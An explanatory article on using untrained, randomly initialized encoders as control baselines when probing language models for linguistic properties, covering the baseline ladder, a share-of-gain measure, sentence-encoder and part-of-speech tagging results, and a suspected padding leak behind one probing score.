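# Randomly initialized and untrained encoders as baselines for probing

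## What is an untrained encoder baseline?

An untrained encoder baseline is a control experiment in research on neural networks that process language. To test whether a network has learned a property of language, such as the difference between nouns and verbs, researchers commonly train a small classifier to predict that property from the network's internal vectors. The baseline repeats this test on a network of the same design with random weights. If the classifier does nearly as well there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence that the network learned the property in training. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), lists several studies from 2018 onwards that made this comparison, and notes that all of them could decode significant information even from random features.

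### Embeddings, encoders and pretraining

A neural network computes with numbers, so a language model first looks up each word's embedding in a table. An embedding is a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. It doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence, so "back" gets the same embedding in "back the bill" as in "my back hurts". Many models split rare words into pieces and give each piece its own embedding. Layer 0 refers to these word or subword embeddings before the network mixes in any context.

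An encoder is a network that turns a sentence into one vector per word or one vector for the whole sentence. Its weights stay fixed while researchers study it. Most experiments on random weights use one of two designs.

The older design is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, write the simplest recurrent network as h(t) = g(U·h(t−1) + W·e(t)). Here e(t) is the embedding of the current word, h(t−1) is the summary after the previous word, U and W are tables of weights, and g is a fixed non-linear function. An LSTM adds a second memory vector and a set of gates. Each gate controls what the network erases, adds or passes on by multiplying the entries of a vector by numbers between 0 and 1. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM,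 runs one LSTM from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their two summaries for each word end to end, so the vector for "back" depends on the words on both sides of it.

A transformer, the design behind BERT and current large language models, keeps no running summary. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes each of its layers as working in two steps. Attention heads move information between positions in the sentence, and a small feed-forward network then computes on the result. The term "contextual weights" covers both the recurrent weights of an LSTM and the attention and feed-forward weights of a transformer, which belong to the part of each model that mixes information between words.

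All these weights start out as random numbers, and pretraining changes them. For example, a language model is trained on a large body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct words slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in it. Other systems can then reuse the vectors that the trained network produces. An untrained encoder is the same network before any pretraining.

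### A probe for parts of speech

In the sentence "Janet will back the bill", an example from the same textbook, a linguist would tag the words as proper noun, modal verb, verb, determiner and noun. Someone with a dictionary could tag most of them without looking at the sentence, but not "back". Jurafsky and Martin list six parts of speech for it, including adjective ("a back seat"), noun ("in the back") and adverb ("twenty-one back then"). Only the neighbouring words show that it is a verb here, because it follows "will".

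To find out whether an encoder's vectors carry this information, a researcher runs the sentence through the encoder and saves the five vectors it produces. The researcher does the same for many other sentences that already have correct tags, usually from the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with 45 tags and about 40,000 training sentences. The researcher then trains a probe, a small supervised model that predicts a property from an encoder's vectors. The simplest kind is linear. It has one list of weights per tag, multiplies the vector by each list to get 45 scores, and picks the tag with the highest score. Other probes add a hidden layer or two. Training adjusts the probe and leaves the encoder unchanged. The result is the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training.

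The probe gets one vector at a time, so it can tag "back" correctly in this sentence and differently in another only if the vector for "back" differs between the two. The layer 0 embedding of "back" is the same in every sentence, but an encoder's output for the word can differ.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, a pretrained BiLSTM language model from 2018. A linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer correctly identified the part of speech of 97.2% of words, and a probe with one hidden layer did so for 97.3%. These results seem to show that ELMo learned parts of speech by predicting words.

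Many papers draw conclusions of this kind. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, gave the example of a probe for verb tense, whose success would mean that the pretrained encoder is storing readable tense information. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), a study of word vectors in large language models, likewise states that if a probe succeeds, one can infer that the model's representations encode the knowledge in question.

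Saying that vectors encode a property is different from saying that the network learned the property in training, or that it uses the property to make predictions. The first claim may be true even of an untrained network. The third is the strongest, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that successful decoding does not settle it. Comparison with a random network helps test whether the property was learned, but it cannot show that the network uses the property or refute the claim that the vectors encode it.

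### What goes into a score of 97%

People agree with the reference tags in English part-of-speech tagging about 97% of the time, so that is roughly the ceiling on accuracy. The floor is also high. Jurafsky and Martin report that a lookup table that gives every word its most frequent tag, ignoring context, reaches about 92%. In the *Wall Street Journal* text, 45% of running words belong to word types with only one possible tag. If the table gets all of those right, it must also be right on about 85% of the ambiguous ones to reach 92%, so even ambiguous words mostly occur with their most frequent tag. Using context can therefore add only about five points of accuracy.

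Label frequencies and word identity therefore account for most of the score. A probe that uses only the tag frequencies can predict "noun" and be right some of the time. A probe that can also identify each word can do as well as the lookup table, and this only requires different words to have different vectors.

Pretrained embeddings can provide more than word identity. Pretraining moves words with similar meaning and function closer together, so a probe that has seen "support" and "endorse" as verbs has some basis for tagging a rarer verb absent from its own training sentences. Random embeddings don't provide this help, because each word's vector is arbitrary. The vector is constant, though, so the probe can memorise it if the word appears often enough.

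The architecture also mixes context into a word's vector without any training of the encoder. In the formula for the recurrent network, the vector for "back" contains the previous summary h(t−1), which contains "will". This is true for any values of U that do not erase the summary, including random ones. Random weights scramble the trace of "will", but they do so in the same way every time, so a probe can in principle learn that the resulting pattern goes with a verb.

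The rest comes from the learned contextual weights. For example, pretraining may arrange the vectors so that any modal verb before "back", such as "will", "might" or "should", has the same easily readable effect. People usually mean this when they say that a language model has learned syntax.

The probe's own learning affects all four of these ingredients. For vectors of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe with 45 tags has 45,000 adjustable weights and 40,000 sentences to fit them on. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input without loss. In the limit, probe accuracy would be the same for every lossless encoder, including random ones. This concern is now widely accepted, at least among critics of probing. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions that have leaked into a model's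 training data, reports a consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

### Removing the sources one at a time

An untrained encoder baseline helps researchers judge whether a probe's score is high or low. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on what the same probe could have scored in other conditions, or what a method without a probe could have scored. Researchers have built several such comparisons, and the most relevant here is the random encoder, whose contextual weights are drawn at random and never trained. In a fully random encoder, the word embeddings are random too.

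Papers tend to use "untrained" or "random" both for encoders with random weights that run on pretrained embeddings and for encoders that are random throughout, which has caused some confusion. Conneau and colleagues fed pretrained fastText embeddings, vectors of 300 numbers learned from a large corpus, into encoders with random weights, and described the result as random projections of the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained BiLSTM on ELMo's trained embeddings. The embeddings in these systems already carry information learned from text, and only the contextual weights are untrained. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used a fully random encoder. They drew the weights of an LSTM and its embeddings uniformly from between −0.1 and 0.1, set the biases (the constant terms) to zero, and trained only the probe.

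Set in order, the comparisons form a ladder, and each rung gives the probe one more thing to work with.

| Comparison | What it has available | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class: always guess the commonest label | Label frequencies | Everything about the input |
| Layer 0: probe the embeddings | Label frequencies, word identity, and whatever the embeddings hold | All context |
| Random encoder on the same embeddings | All of the above, plus neighbouring words as the untrained architecture mixes them | Learned contextual weights |
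| Trained encoder | All four sources | Nothing |

The accuracy of the majority-class baseline depends on the task. Conneau and colleagues balanced their data so that every class appears equally often, so guessing the majority class scores 50% on their two-way tasks and only 5% on a task with twenty classes. For part-of-speech tagging, researchers usually add a baseline between majority class and layer 0, a lookup table that assigns one tag to each word. This separates the effect of word identity from anything more that trained embeddings provide.

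Subtracting layer 0's probe score from the random encoder's gives the contribution of the architecture, and subtracting the random encoder's score from the trained encoder's gives the contribution of the learned contextual weights. These differences do not show how the trained network produces its score. Training may well discard information that a random network passes along, and the trained network may not get context the same way. The second difference is therefore a net amount, equal to what pretraining added for this probe minus what it discarded.

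One number condenses the upper part of the ladder. The share of gain is the part of the improvement over layer 0 that a random encoder already achieves:

share of gain = (random score − layer-0 score) / (trained score − layer-0 score)

In an invented example, a probe scores 80% on layer 0, 88% on the random encoder and 90% on the trained one. The random encoder gains eight points over layer 0 and the trained encoder gains ten, so the random encoder's share of the gain is 0.8. Four fifths of the apparent benefit of the pretrained encoder therefore came from the architecture. If the random encoder had scored 82%, its share would be 0.2, and most of the gain would come from the learned weights. Dividing the random score by the trained score would obscure this difference, since 88/90 and 82/90 are both above 0.9.

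The share is negative when the random encoder does worse than layer 0, which happens if mixing blurs the word's identity more than the context helps. It exceeds 1 when the random encoder beats the trained one. It is also unstable when the trained encoder barely improves on layer 0. If layer 0 scores 89% and the trained encoder 90%, half a point of noise in the random encoder's score moves the share by 0.5. With a fully random encoder, the share can understate the architecture's contribution, because the trained encoder benefits from trained embeddings and the random one doesn't have them. Like any probing score, the share also depends on the probe and the amount of labelled data, so a bigger probe or fewer sentences may give a different result for the same two networks.

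An untrained encoder baseline keeps the real task but uses a network with random weights. It is easy to confuse with the other well-known control, random labels, which Hewitt and Liang use with a trained network. They give each word type an arbitrary label that a probe can only memorise. The probe's selectivity is the gap between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on this control task.

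The gap between a probe's scores on a pretrained network and on a randomly initialized copy measures how much pretraining adds to what the probe can read from the network. A gap of two or three points could mean that pretraining taught the network little about the property. It could also mean that the network learned a great deal, but the probe learned enough from tens of thousands of labelled sentences to make up most of the difference on the random copy.

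## How well do random sentence encoders do?

Many early experiments with random weights used sentence encoders, which turn each sentence into a single vector that other systems can use to classify reviews or find paraphrases. Between about 2015 and 2018, researchers trained these encoders to translate, predict neighbouring sentences or judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they disagreed about which task gave the best vectors. Some included untrained encoders as a baseline, and these came surprisingly close to matching the trained ones.

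### Ten probing tasks, three architectures

Conneau and colleagues built ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences taken from books. Two surface tasks cover the sentence's length and which one of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. Three syntactic tasks cover the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree, and whether two adjacent words have been swapped. Three more cover the tense of the main verb and the number (singular or plural) of its subject and object. In the last two, the probe must detect a word that doesn't belong or two clauses in the wrong order.

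The comparison covers three architectures. Two are BiLSTMs that differ only in pooling, the step that combines the word vectors into one sentence vector. BiLSTM-last keeps the final state, while BiLSTM-max takes the largest value of each vector entry across the sentence. The third, a gated convolutional network, computes each position from a small window of neighbours, repeats this over eight layers, and then also takes the maximum. All three, including the untrained versions, used pretrained fastText embeddings.

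The table gives accuracy in per cent for the untrained encoders and for the same architectures after training on English–French translation with about two million sentences. The "averaged vectors" column uses the mean of the fastText embeddings without an encoder, which is the sentence-level counterpart of layer 0.

| Task | Averaged vectors | BiLSTM-max untrained | BiLSTM-max trained | BiLSTM-last untrained | BiLSTM-last trained | ConvNet untrained | ConvNet trained |
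|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 36.7 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 84.8 |
| Word content | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 55.6 | 17.1 | 41.3 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 28.5 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 44.6 |
| Top phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 76.3 | 81.6 | 47.5 | 77.6 |
| Swapped words | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| Verb tense | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 84.9 | 88.1 | 78.2 | 87.9 |
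| Subject number | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 72.2 | 88.8 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 74.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 | 86.6 |
| Odd word out | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 61.4 | 66.1 |
| Swapped clauses | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 59.6 | 72.0 |

Training on translation improves BiLSTM-max by only 1.4 points on average across the ten tasks. This average is misleading because of one task, word content, on which the untrained encoder scores 88.8% and the trained one 58.3%. Without word content, training improves the average by 4.9 points.

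A trained encoder may still store the words despite the drop on word content. Conneau and colleagues also trained a BiLSTM-max as an autoencoder, which has to reproduce its input, and it scored 17.5% on word content. A network can hardly reproduce a sentence without storing its words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder stores them in a complex form that the probe can't easily read. A random encoder leaves the words closer to their original embeddings.

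For BiLSTM-max, the untrained encoder's share of the trained encoder's improvement over averaged vectors varies widely by task. It is about a quarter on object number and top phrases, a little under half on subject number, about two thirds on tree depth and swapped clauses, 0.86 on swapped words, and 1.0 on the odd word out. These shares include the effect of taking a maximum instead of a mean, because Conneau and colleagues did not report results for max-pooled embeddings without an encoder. Verb tense is not useful for this comparison because averaged vectors already score 89.1%. They score this high because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most other verbs in the sentence.

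The two max-pooled architectures score close together after training but start far apart. On the top-phrases task, the convolutional network rises from 47.5% untrained to 77.6% trained, and the BiLSTM-max from 71.8% to 81.9%. Much of the difference between these gains, 30 points and 10, comes from how poorly a random convolutional network preserves its input. The gains alone therefore don't show that the convolutional network learned three times as much syntax from the same translation data.

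Training can also lower every probing score and still produce a more useful encoder. One BiLSTM-max in the study learned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored below the untrained BiLSTM-max on all ten probing tasks, but it averaged 83.8 on ten practical tasks, such as classifying reviews and judging similarity, against 79.9 for the untrained encoder. (The average mixes accuracies with correlations, so it is only a rough guide.) Two other kinds of training left the network less useful than random weights did, with averages of 74.2 for the autoencoder and 70.8 for a BiLSTM-max trained to produce parse trees. Averaged vectors, which use no encoder, scored 80.9, slightly better than the untrained encoder.

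### Building a better random encoder

That study used untrained copies of trained encoders. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, instead tried to build good random encoders and measure how much better trained encoders do. Each of their three designs starts from pretrained GloVe embeddings, e(1) to e(n), with 300 numbers per word, and produces a sentence vector of 4,096 numbers.

The simplest is a bag of random embedding projections:

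h = pool(W·e(1), …, W·e(n))

W is a 4,096 by 300 matrix of random weights, drawn uniformly from between −1/√300 and 1/√300 (about ±0.058). The pooling function is a mean or a maximum. Each word is projected separately and pooling ignores order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. With mean pooling, the projection adds no information, because the mean of the projected words equals the projection of their mean. A linear probe could do equally well on the original 300-dimensional mean. With maximum pooling, each entry records how far the most extreme word lies along a random direction in the embedding space, given by a row of W, and this information is lost in the mean.

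The second design is a random BiLSTM with max pooling:

h = max(BiLSTM(e(1), …, e(n)))

Its weights are also uniform random numbers, with a range that shrinks as the hidden state grows. Here word order matters.

The third is an echo state network, a recurrent network designed from the start to keep its recurrent weights random:

h̃(t) = g(W_in·e(t) + W_h·h(t−1) + b)

h(t) = (1 − α)·h(t−1) + α·h̃(t)

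W_in, W_h and b are random, g is a fixed non-linear function, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly new words replace the old state. When α is near 0, the state changes slowly and retains information about earlier words for longer, and when α is 1, the network becomes the simple recurrent network. Wieting and Kiela ran one such network in each direction, joined the states and took the maximum. Users normally scale W_h so that the influence of old inputs fades, a property called the echo state property.

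In all three cases, Wieting and Kiela trained only a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on top of the sentence vector. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds, so their averages don't depend on a single draw of the weights.

The evaluation used *SentEval*, a standard toolkit that Conneau and Kiela (2018) released so that researchers could compare sentence encoders on the same tasks. The tasks cover the sentiment of film and product reviews, subjectivity, opinion polarity, question type, inference, paraphrase and similarity. The two main trained encoders used for comparison were SkipThought, a 2015 encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences in books, and InferSent, a 2017 BiLSTM with max pooling trained on natural language inference.

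InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought was 0.4 points behind it. Wieting and Kiela wrote that modern sentence embeddings gain "surprisingly little" over random methods.

Comparing the random encoders with InferSent is cleaner than comparing them with SkipThought. InferSent has the same architecture, number of dimensions (4,096) and kind of input as the random BiLSTM, so almost the only difference is whether the contextual weights were trained. SkipThought learned its word embeddings from a corpus of books along with its other weights, while the random encoders started from GloVe vectors trained on a far larger corpus. A random encoder may therefore have outperformed SkipThought more because of GloVe than because of any weakness in training a model to predict neighbouring sentences.

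Differences in dimension can also make comparisons unfair. A 4,096-dimensional vector gives a linear probe nearly 14 times as many weights as a 300-dimensional GloVe average. Earlier papers had often compared large trained encoders with small averages and credited the difference to training. Wieting and Kiela's random encoders beat plain averaging of the same embeddings, even though their contextual weights were untrained. Wieting and Kiela then tested the effect of size alone by widening the random encoders to 24,576 dimensions, six times the original size. Scores rose again and the gap to the trained encoders narrowed further, which is consistent with Cover's theorem that points are easier to separate linearly in more dimensions. A fair test therefore compares a trained encoder with a random one of the same width.

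This also helps explain why the untrained BiLSTM-max of Conneau and colleagues did slightly worse than averaged vectors on the practical tasks. It had two layers of 512 hidden units, far fewer units than Wieting and Kiela used.

An average gain of 1.7 points can include large gains on particular tasks. When Conneau and colleagues trained their BiLSTM-max on natural language inference, accuracy on product reviews rose from 78.2% to 86.7%, but on subjectivity the trained and untrained encoders both scored 90.0%.

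The small benefit from training is also partly due to the choice of tasks. Across more than 40 sentence embeddings, Conneau and colleagues found that the score on word content correlated positively with performance on every practical task in the toolkit. For example, knowing which words a review contains is usually enough to tell whether it is favourable. Random encoders preserve this information, which gives them an advantage on these tasks. A test set that depended more on sentence structure would probably have shown a larger benefit from training.

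Wieting and Kiela ran the ten probing tasks on their random encoders with the same linear classifier. The random encoders matched the trained ones on tasks that depend mainly on which words are present, such as word content, but did worse on tasks that depend on word order. Random recurrent weights carry some information about order, but training makes it considerably easier to decode.

### A conflict over the odd word out

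The two papers' results differ by more than 23 points on one probing task, semantic odd man out (SOMO). Conneau and colleagues replaced one noun or verb in a sentence with another, for example "ploy" with "spoonful" in a sentence that ends "if it was real or a ploy". They chose replacements that form pairs with the neighbouring words about as common as the original pairs, so that counting pairs would not reveal the change. The probe classifies each sentence as original or modified. Guessing scores 50%, and the majority vote of human judges was right 81.2% of the time.

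Conneau and colleagues report 73.3% for the untrained BiLSTM-max, while Wieting and Kiela report 49.7% for their random LSTM, which is no better than guessing. If the higher figure is sound, a network with random weights can detect words that don't fit the meaning of a sentence nearly as well as people can. The result puzzled Conneau and colleagues because averaged embeddings fail on the task, and word positions shouldn't help when the replaced word can be anywhere. They concluded that the architecture must encode some helpful prior.

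The experiments differ in several ways, most of which don't explain the conflict:

- **The probe.** The 73.3% comes from a probe with a hidden layer, and Wieting and Kiela used a linear one. But Conneau and colleagues also ran a linear probe, and it scored 73.0%.
- **The embeddings.** One study used fastText and the other GloVe. Averaged fastText vectors score only 54.2% on the task, so the answer is not in the individual embeddings, though an interaction with the encoder remains possible.
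- **The size.** Wieting and Kiela's encoder was much wider. A wider random encoder should do better, if anything.
- **The pooling.** Both studies took a maximum. They may not have taken it over the same positions, however.

The scores within the first study also point to pooling. BiLSTM-last never gets above 55.6% on SOMO, with or without training. BiLSTM-max scores between 73.2% and 73.6% without training and after six of the seven kinds of training. The exception is training on inference, after which it scores 62.1%. Encoders trained on such different tasks are unlikely to be equally good at judging meaning, so the nearly constant score looks more like a limit set by something they share.

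Wieting and Kiela found a possible cause in the way existing code handled max pooling. The code processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros to make them equal in length. Suppose one entry of the vector takes the values −0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 over a three-word sentence, so its maximum is −0.1. If the batch also contains a four-word sentence, the shorter one gets a padding position with the value 0, and code that includes this position in the maximum returns 0. A sentence's vector then depends on which other sentences are in its batch.

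The code for *Don't Judge a Language Model by Its Last Layer* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) includes a copy of the SentEval toolkit that contains both behaviours. Version 1 of InferSent includes the padding zeros when it takes the maximum, while version 2 first replaces them with minus one billion so that they are never selected.

That alone would only add noise, but the same copy also sorts the probing sentences by length and then by label before dividing them into batches. Within each length, the modified SOMO sentences come before the originals. A batch that spans two lengths therefore contains originals of the shorter length, which get padding, and modified sentences of the longer length, which don't. The probe could then learn to identify originals from traces of padding, without any information about meaning.

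The link between this leak and the 73.3% is an inference. No published source confirms it, and there seems to be no erratum or independent replication of the figure. The inference is consistent with a comparison that Conneau and colleagues made between the untrained encoder's labels and human ones. The model had labeled 83% of the sentences as modified, although only about half of them were. A probe that labeled a sentence original only when it detected a trace of padding would make this kind of error. If all its "original" labels were correct, an accuracy of 73.3% would mean that it labeled about 77% of sentences as modified.

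The amount of padding is harder to reconcile. With the toolkit's default of 128 sentences per batch and lengths from 5 to 28 words, about 23 batches would mix two lengths. That is roughly 30% of the test batches but only 3% of the training batches, which may be too few for the probe to learn to use the padding. Larger batches would make the leak stronger, and the code behind the 2018 results may have differed from the later copy. Rerunning the untrained encoder with the padding excluded would settle the matter.

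For now, SOMO is poor evidence that random networks capture meaning. The scores on swapped words also call for some caution, because the same sorting applies to that task. They rise from 49.8% for the untrained BiLSTM-last to 70.6% for the untrained BiLSTM-max. Part of the rise may be genuine, since a maximum over all positions keeps local detail that a final state loses.

### Later encoders

SkipThought, InferSent and the translation encoders date from 2015 to 2018, before large pretrained transformers replaced them. The gain of 1.7 points over random weights was measured on those systems and tasks, and can't be assumed to hold for current embedding models.

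In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested whether comparisons between encoders depend on choices unrelated to the encoders. They compared a newer set of seven encoders, including random LSTMs, BERT and the multilingual encoder LASER, on nine English probing tasks that did not include SOMO. They used four types of probe and between 2,000 and 100,000 training sentences. For each type of probe, they correlated the seven encoders' scores at one training size with their scores at another. The average correlation was above 0.8 for three of the probes and 0.6 for the fourth, a naive Bayes classifier. For the least consistent pair of sizes, it fell to between 0.2 and 0.6, depending on the probe. How a random LSTM ranks against trained encoders can therefore change with the size of the probe's training set.

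Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2024), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, gave each token a random vector and combined these into sentence vectors, as a baseline for vectors taken from BERT. On eight tests of semantic similarity, careful post-processing brought the random vectors almost up to BERT's level. The baseline has no encoder to mix context, so the result reflects word identity. Sentences that share words also share random vectors, and sentences that people judge similar often share words.

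BERT is also a weak point of comparison in this setting. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius note that sentence vectors taken directly from its last layer do worse than much simpler models, and that the best results come from further training designed for sentence embeddings. A random baseline that comes close to unmodified BERT may still do much worse than an encoder with that extra training.

The nearest evidence for such encoders comes from networks that start from random weights but then receive some training. *Cropping outperforms dropout* trained its models by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give similar vectors to two excerpts from the same text.

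*Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) compared a pretrained transformer, MPNet, with two models that had no pretraining. It trained all three on the ICLR dataset and then tested them on MTEB, a broad benchmark of embedding tasks. A transformer with BERT's architecture that started from random weights scored 18.9 percentage points below MPNet, and a table of token embeddings with no transformer on top scored 13.4 points below.

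Those gaps are much larger than the 1.7 points between InferSent and the best random encoder, but they measure something else, because both weaker models learned their word embeddings from one specialised dataset, whereas Wieting and Kiela gave their random encoders embeddings from a huge general corpus. A direct counterpart to their experiment would put random contextual weights on top of a current embedding model's token embeddings, at the same width, and evaluate the result on MTEB. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

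## Why can a probe tag words from a random LSTM?

Zhang and Bowman found that a probe could correctly tag 93.8% of words from an LSTM with random embeddings and random contextual weights. This is surprising because the tag of an ambiguous word depends on its neighbours, and in the sentence experiments random encoders did worst on tasks that depend on word order.

They compared this LSTM with similar encoders trained to translate English into German, predict the next word, predict a neighbouring sentence (skip-thought), or reproduce the input (autoencoding). The encoders have two bidirectional layers with 500 units in each direction, except for a forward language model, which has 1,000 units and runs only from left to right. The bidirectional language model joins the vectors of separately trained forward and backward models. All the training text came from the same news collection, in amounts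 from 1 million to 63 million sentences, although only 5 million translated sentences were available.

The probe has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and its input is one word's vector from one layer of the encoder. One of its tasks is part-of-speech tagging with the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank. The other is tagging with 1,327 supertags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which describe what a word combines with. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "the" is NP/N, which means it takes a noun (N) on its right and forms a noun phrase (NP). The supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP, which means it takes a noun phrase on its right ("the office") and another on its left (the subject) to form a sentence (S). Without an object, as in "she was running", the supertag would be S\NP, but the part of speech would stay the same. Together, a sentence's supertags leave only a few possible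 parses.

### Fewer labels, a larger gap

The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, after training on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. For each kind of encoder, it shows the best result across all contextual layers and amounts of pretraining.

| | Parts of speech, all | 10% | 1% | Supertags, all | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |
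| Random embeddings (layer 0) | 90.2 | 88.3 | 79.5 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 59.3 |
| Random LSTM | 93.8 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| Autoencoder | 93.1 | 90.3 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| Skip-thought | 95.6 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 78.4 |
| Translation | 96.0 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Forward language model | 95.4 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 84.9 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Bidirectional language model | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 83.9 |

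When the probe is trained on all the labels, the random LSTM comes within 3.2 points of the best language model on parts of speech and within 7.7 on supertags. Its share of gain over the random embeddings is 0.53 on parts of speech and 0.64 on supertags. On supertags it beats the forward language model, which was trained on as many as 63 million sentences but has no access to the words on the right. A verb's supertag often depends on whether an object follows, so access to both sides helped slightly more than that training on this task.

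This advantage disappears when labels are scarce. With 10% of the labels, the random LSTM's share of gain falls to 0.29 on parts of speech and 0.40 on supertags. With 1%, the shares are −0.33 and about 0.1, and the random LSTM does worse than a table of each word's most frequent tag. When the labels are cut from the full set to 1%, the best language model loses 2.2 points on parts of speech and the random LSTM loses 19.3.

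About half of the resulting 20-point gap is already present in the embeddings, before either network mixes in any context, so learned contextual weights don't explain all of it. With 1% of the labels, a probe scores 89.7% on the language model's embeddings and 79.5% on the random ones. With all the labels, the two score almost the same, because the probe has enough examples to memorise an arbitrary vector for each common word. Zhang and Bowman did not test random contextual weights on trained embeddings, which would have separated the effect of the embeddings from that of the contextual weights.

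The amount of labelled data can also change which encoder scores higher. The random LSTM beats every autoencoder on both tasks with all the labels, but the best autoencoder leads by almost 8 points on each task with 1% of them. With 10%, the autoencoder leads on supertags but trails by 0.3 points on parts of speech. Taken alone, the result with all the labels suggests that a network learns nothing useful about syntax by learning to reproduce sentences. Much of the autoencoder's part-of-speech advantage at 1% again comes from embeddings, since the best autoencoder embeddings alone score 84.2%, higher than any autoencoder's contextual layers.

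### Memorising word configurations

Zhang and Bowman proposed that the probe reads the identity of neighbouring words from the random vectors and memorises which tags go with which configurations of words. For example, "run" is a noun in "the run" and a verb in "to run". If the vector for "run" reveals both the word itself and the word before it, a probe could in principle tag it with a lookup table:

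| Previous word | Current word | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| the | run | noun |
| a | run | noun |
| to | run | verb |
| will | run | verb |

This table gives the right answers without any general categories for determiners or modal verbs. But it has no entry for "my run" or "might run", and "the walk" needs its own entry even if "the run" is already there. Each new combination takes at least one more labelled example.

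Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, count about 950,000 labelled words in the training part of the treebank. A word that makes up one in 10,000 of them occurs about 95 times, which is enough to include examples with each of the words that most often precede it. In 1% of the data, about 9,500 words, it occurs about once. The table then has only one entry for it, so the probe has no basis for telling its noun uses from its verb uses.

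A real probe can do somewhat better than the table. It can learn that a trace of "the" is evidence for a noun, whatever the current word is, so it needs examples of each previous word but not of every pair. It still has to learn "the", "a", "my" and "this" separately, unless pretraining has given them similar effects on the next word's vector.

Taggers that are literal lookup tables show how much sparse data can hurt accuracy. *Categorizing and Tagging Words*, a chapter in the guide to NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, trains several on 4,160 sentences of news. A table with one tag per word gets 81% of words right in new text. A table that also uses the previous word's tag gets only 10%, partly because it can't tag a word if that word and the previous tag didn't occur together in training, and this leaves the rest of the sentence untagged too. When the larger table falls back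 on the smaller one for combinations it lacks, accuracy rises to 84%.

The random LSTM's contextual vectors mix the current word with its neighbours, which makes the word harder to recognise from a few examples. This may be why the LSTM drops below the most-frequent-tag baseline. With 1% of the labels, part-of-speech accuracy falls from 79.5% on the random embeddings to 74.5% on the first layer and 68.8% on the second. With all the labels, however, accuracy is 3.6 points higher on the first layer than on the embeddings.

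Hewitt and Liang found further evidence that memorising takes more examples than learning a rule. When they cut the training set for probes on trained ELMo to 4,000 or 400 sentences, selectivity on part-of-speech tagging rose, with little loss of accuracy on the real tags. The probes needed fewer sentences to learn the real tags than to learn an arbitrary label for each word. But on a second task, finding the word that each word depends on in the parse, accuracy on the real task also fell considerably. A low score with few labels can therefore mean that the task is hard to learn, even from an encoder that has learned a lot about syntax. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, made this kind of test more formal with codelength, which combines a probe's performance with the effort needed to reach it.

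### Recovering the neighbouring words

The memorisation account requires that a random LSTM's vectors contain enough information to identify the neighbouring words. Zhang and Bowman tested this by training probes to predict a word from the vector of another word a fixed number of positions away. In "I love NLP", for instance, a probe for the word two positions back would have to predict "I" from the vector for "NLP". The possible answers were the roughly 1,000 words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the *Wall Street Journal* text.

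The untrained LSTMs preserve the identity of neighbouring words better than every trained one. This fits the explanation that a probe tags words from a random LSTM by using their neighbours. It is also evidence against the idea that trained encoders owe their tagging scores to the same information alone, because the random LSTM would then tag best, and it does not.

The test is somewhat weakened because its target words exclude "the", "to" and other very common words, which are the most useful for deciding whether "run" is a noun or a verb. A trained encoder might preserve those better than the words in the test. The result also shows only that the neighbours are available to a probe, and a part-of-speech probe may not use them the way the lookup table does.

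Depth affects which neighbours a probe can recover. In both trained and untrained LSTMs, a probe recovers adjacent words better from the first layer and tends to recover more distant words better from the second. In random LSTMs with up to four layers, information about distant words keeps increasing relative to information about near ones as depth increases.

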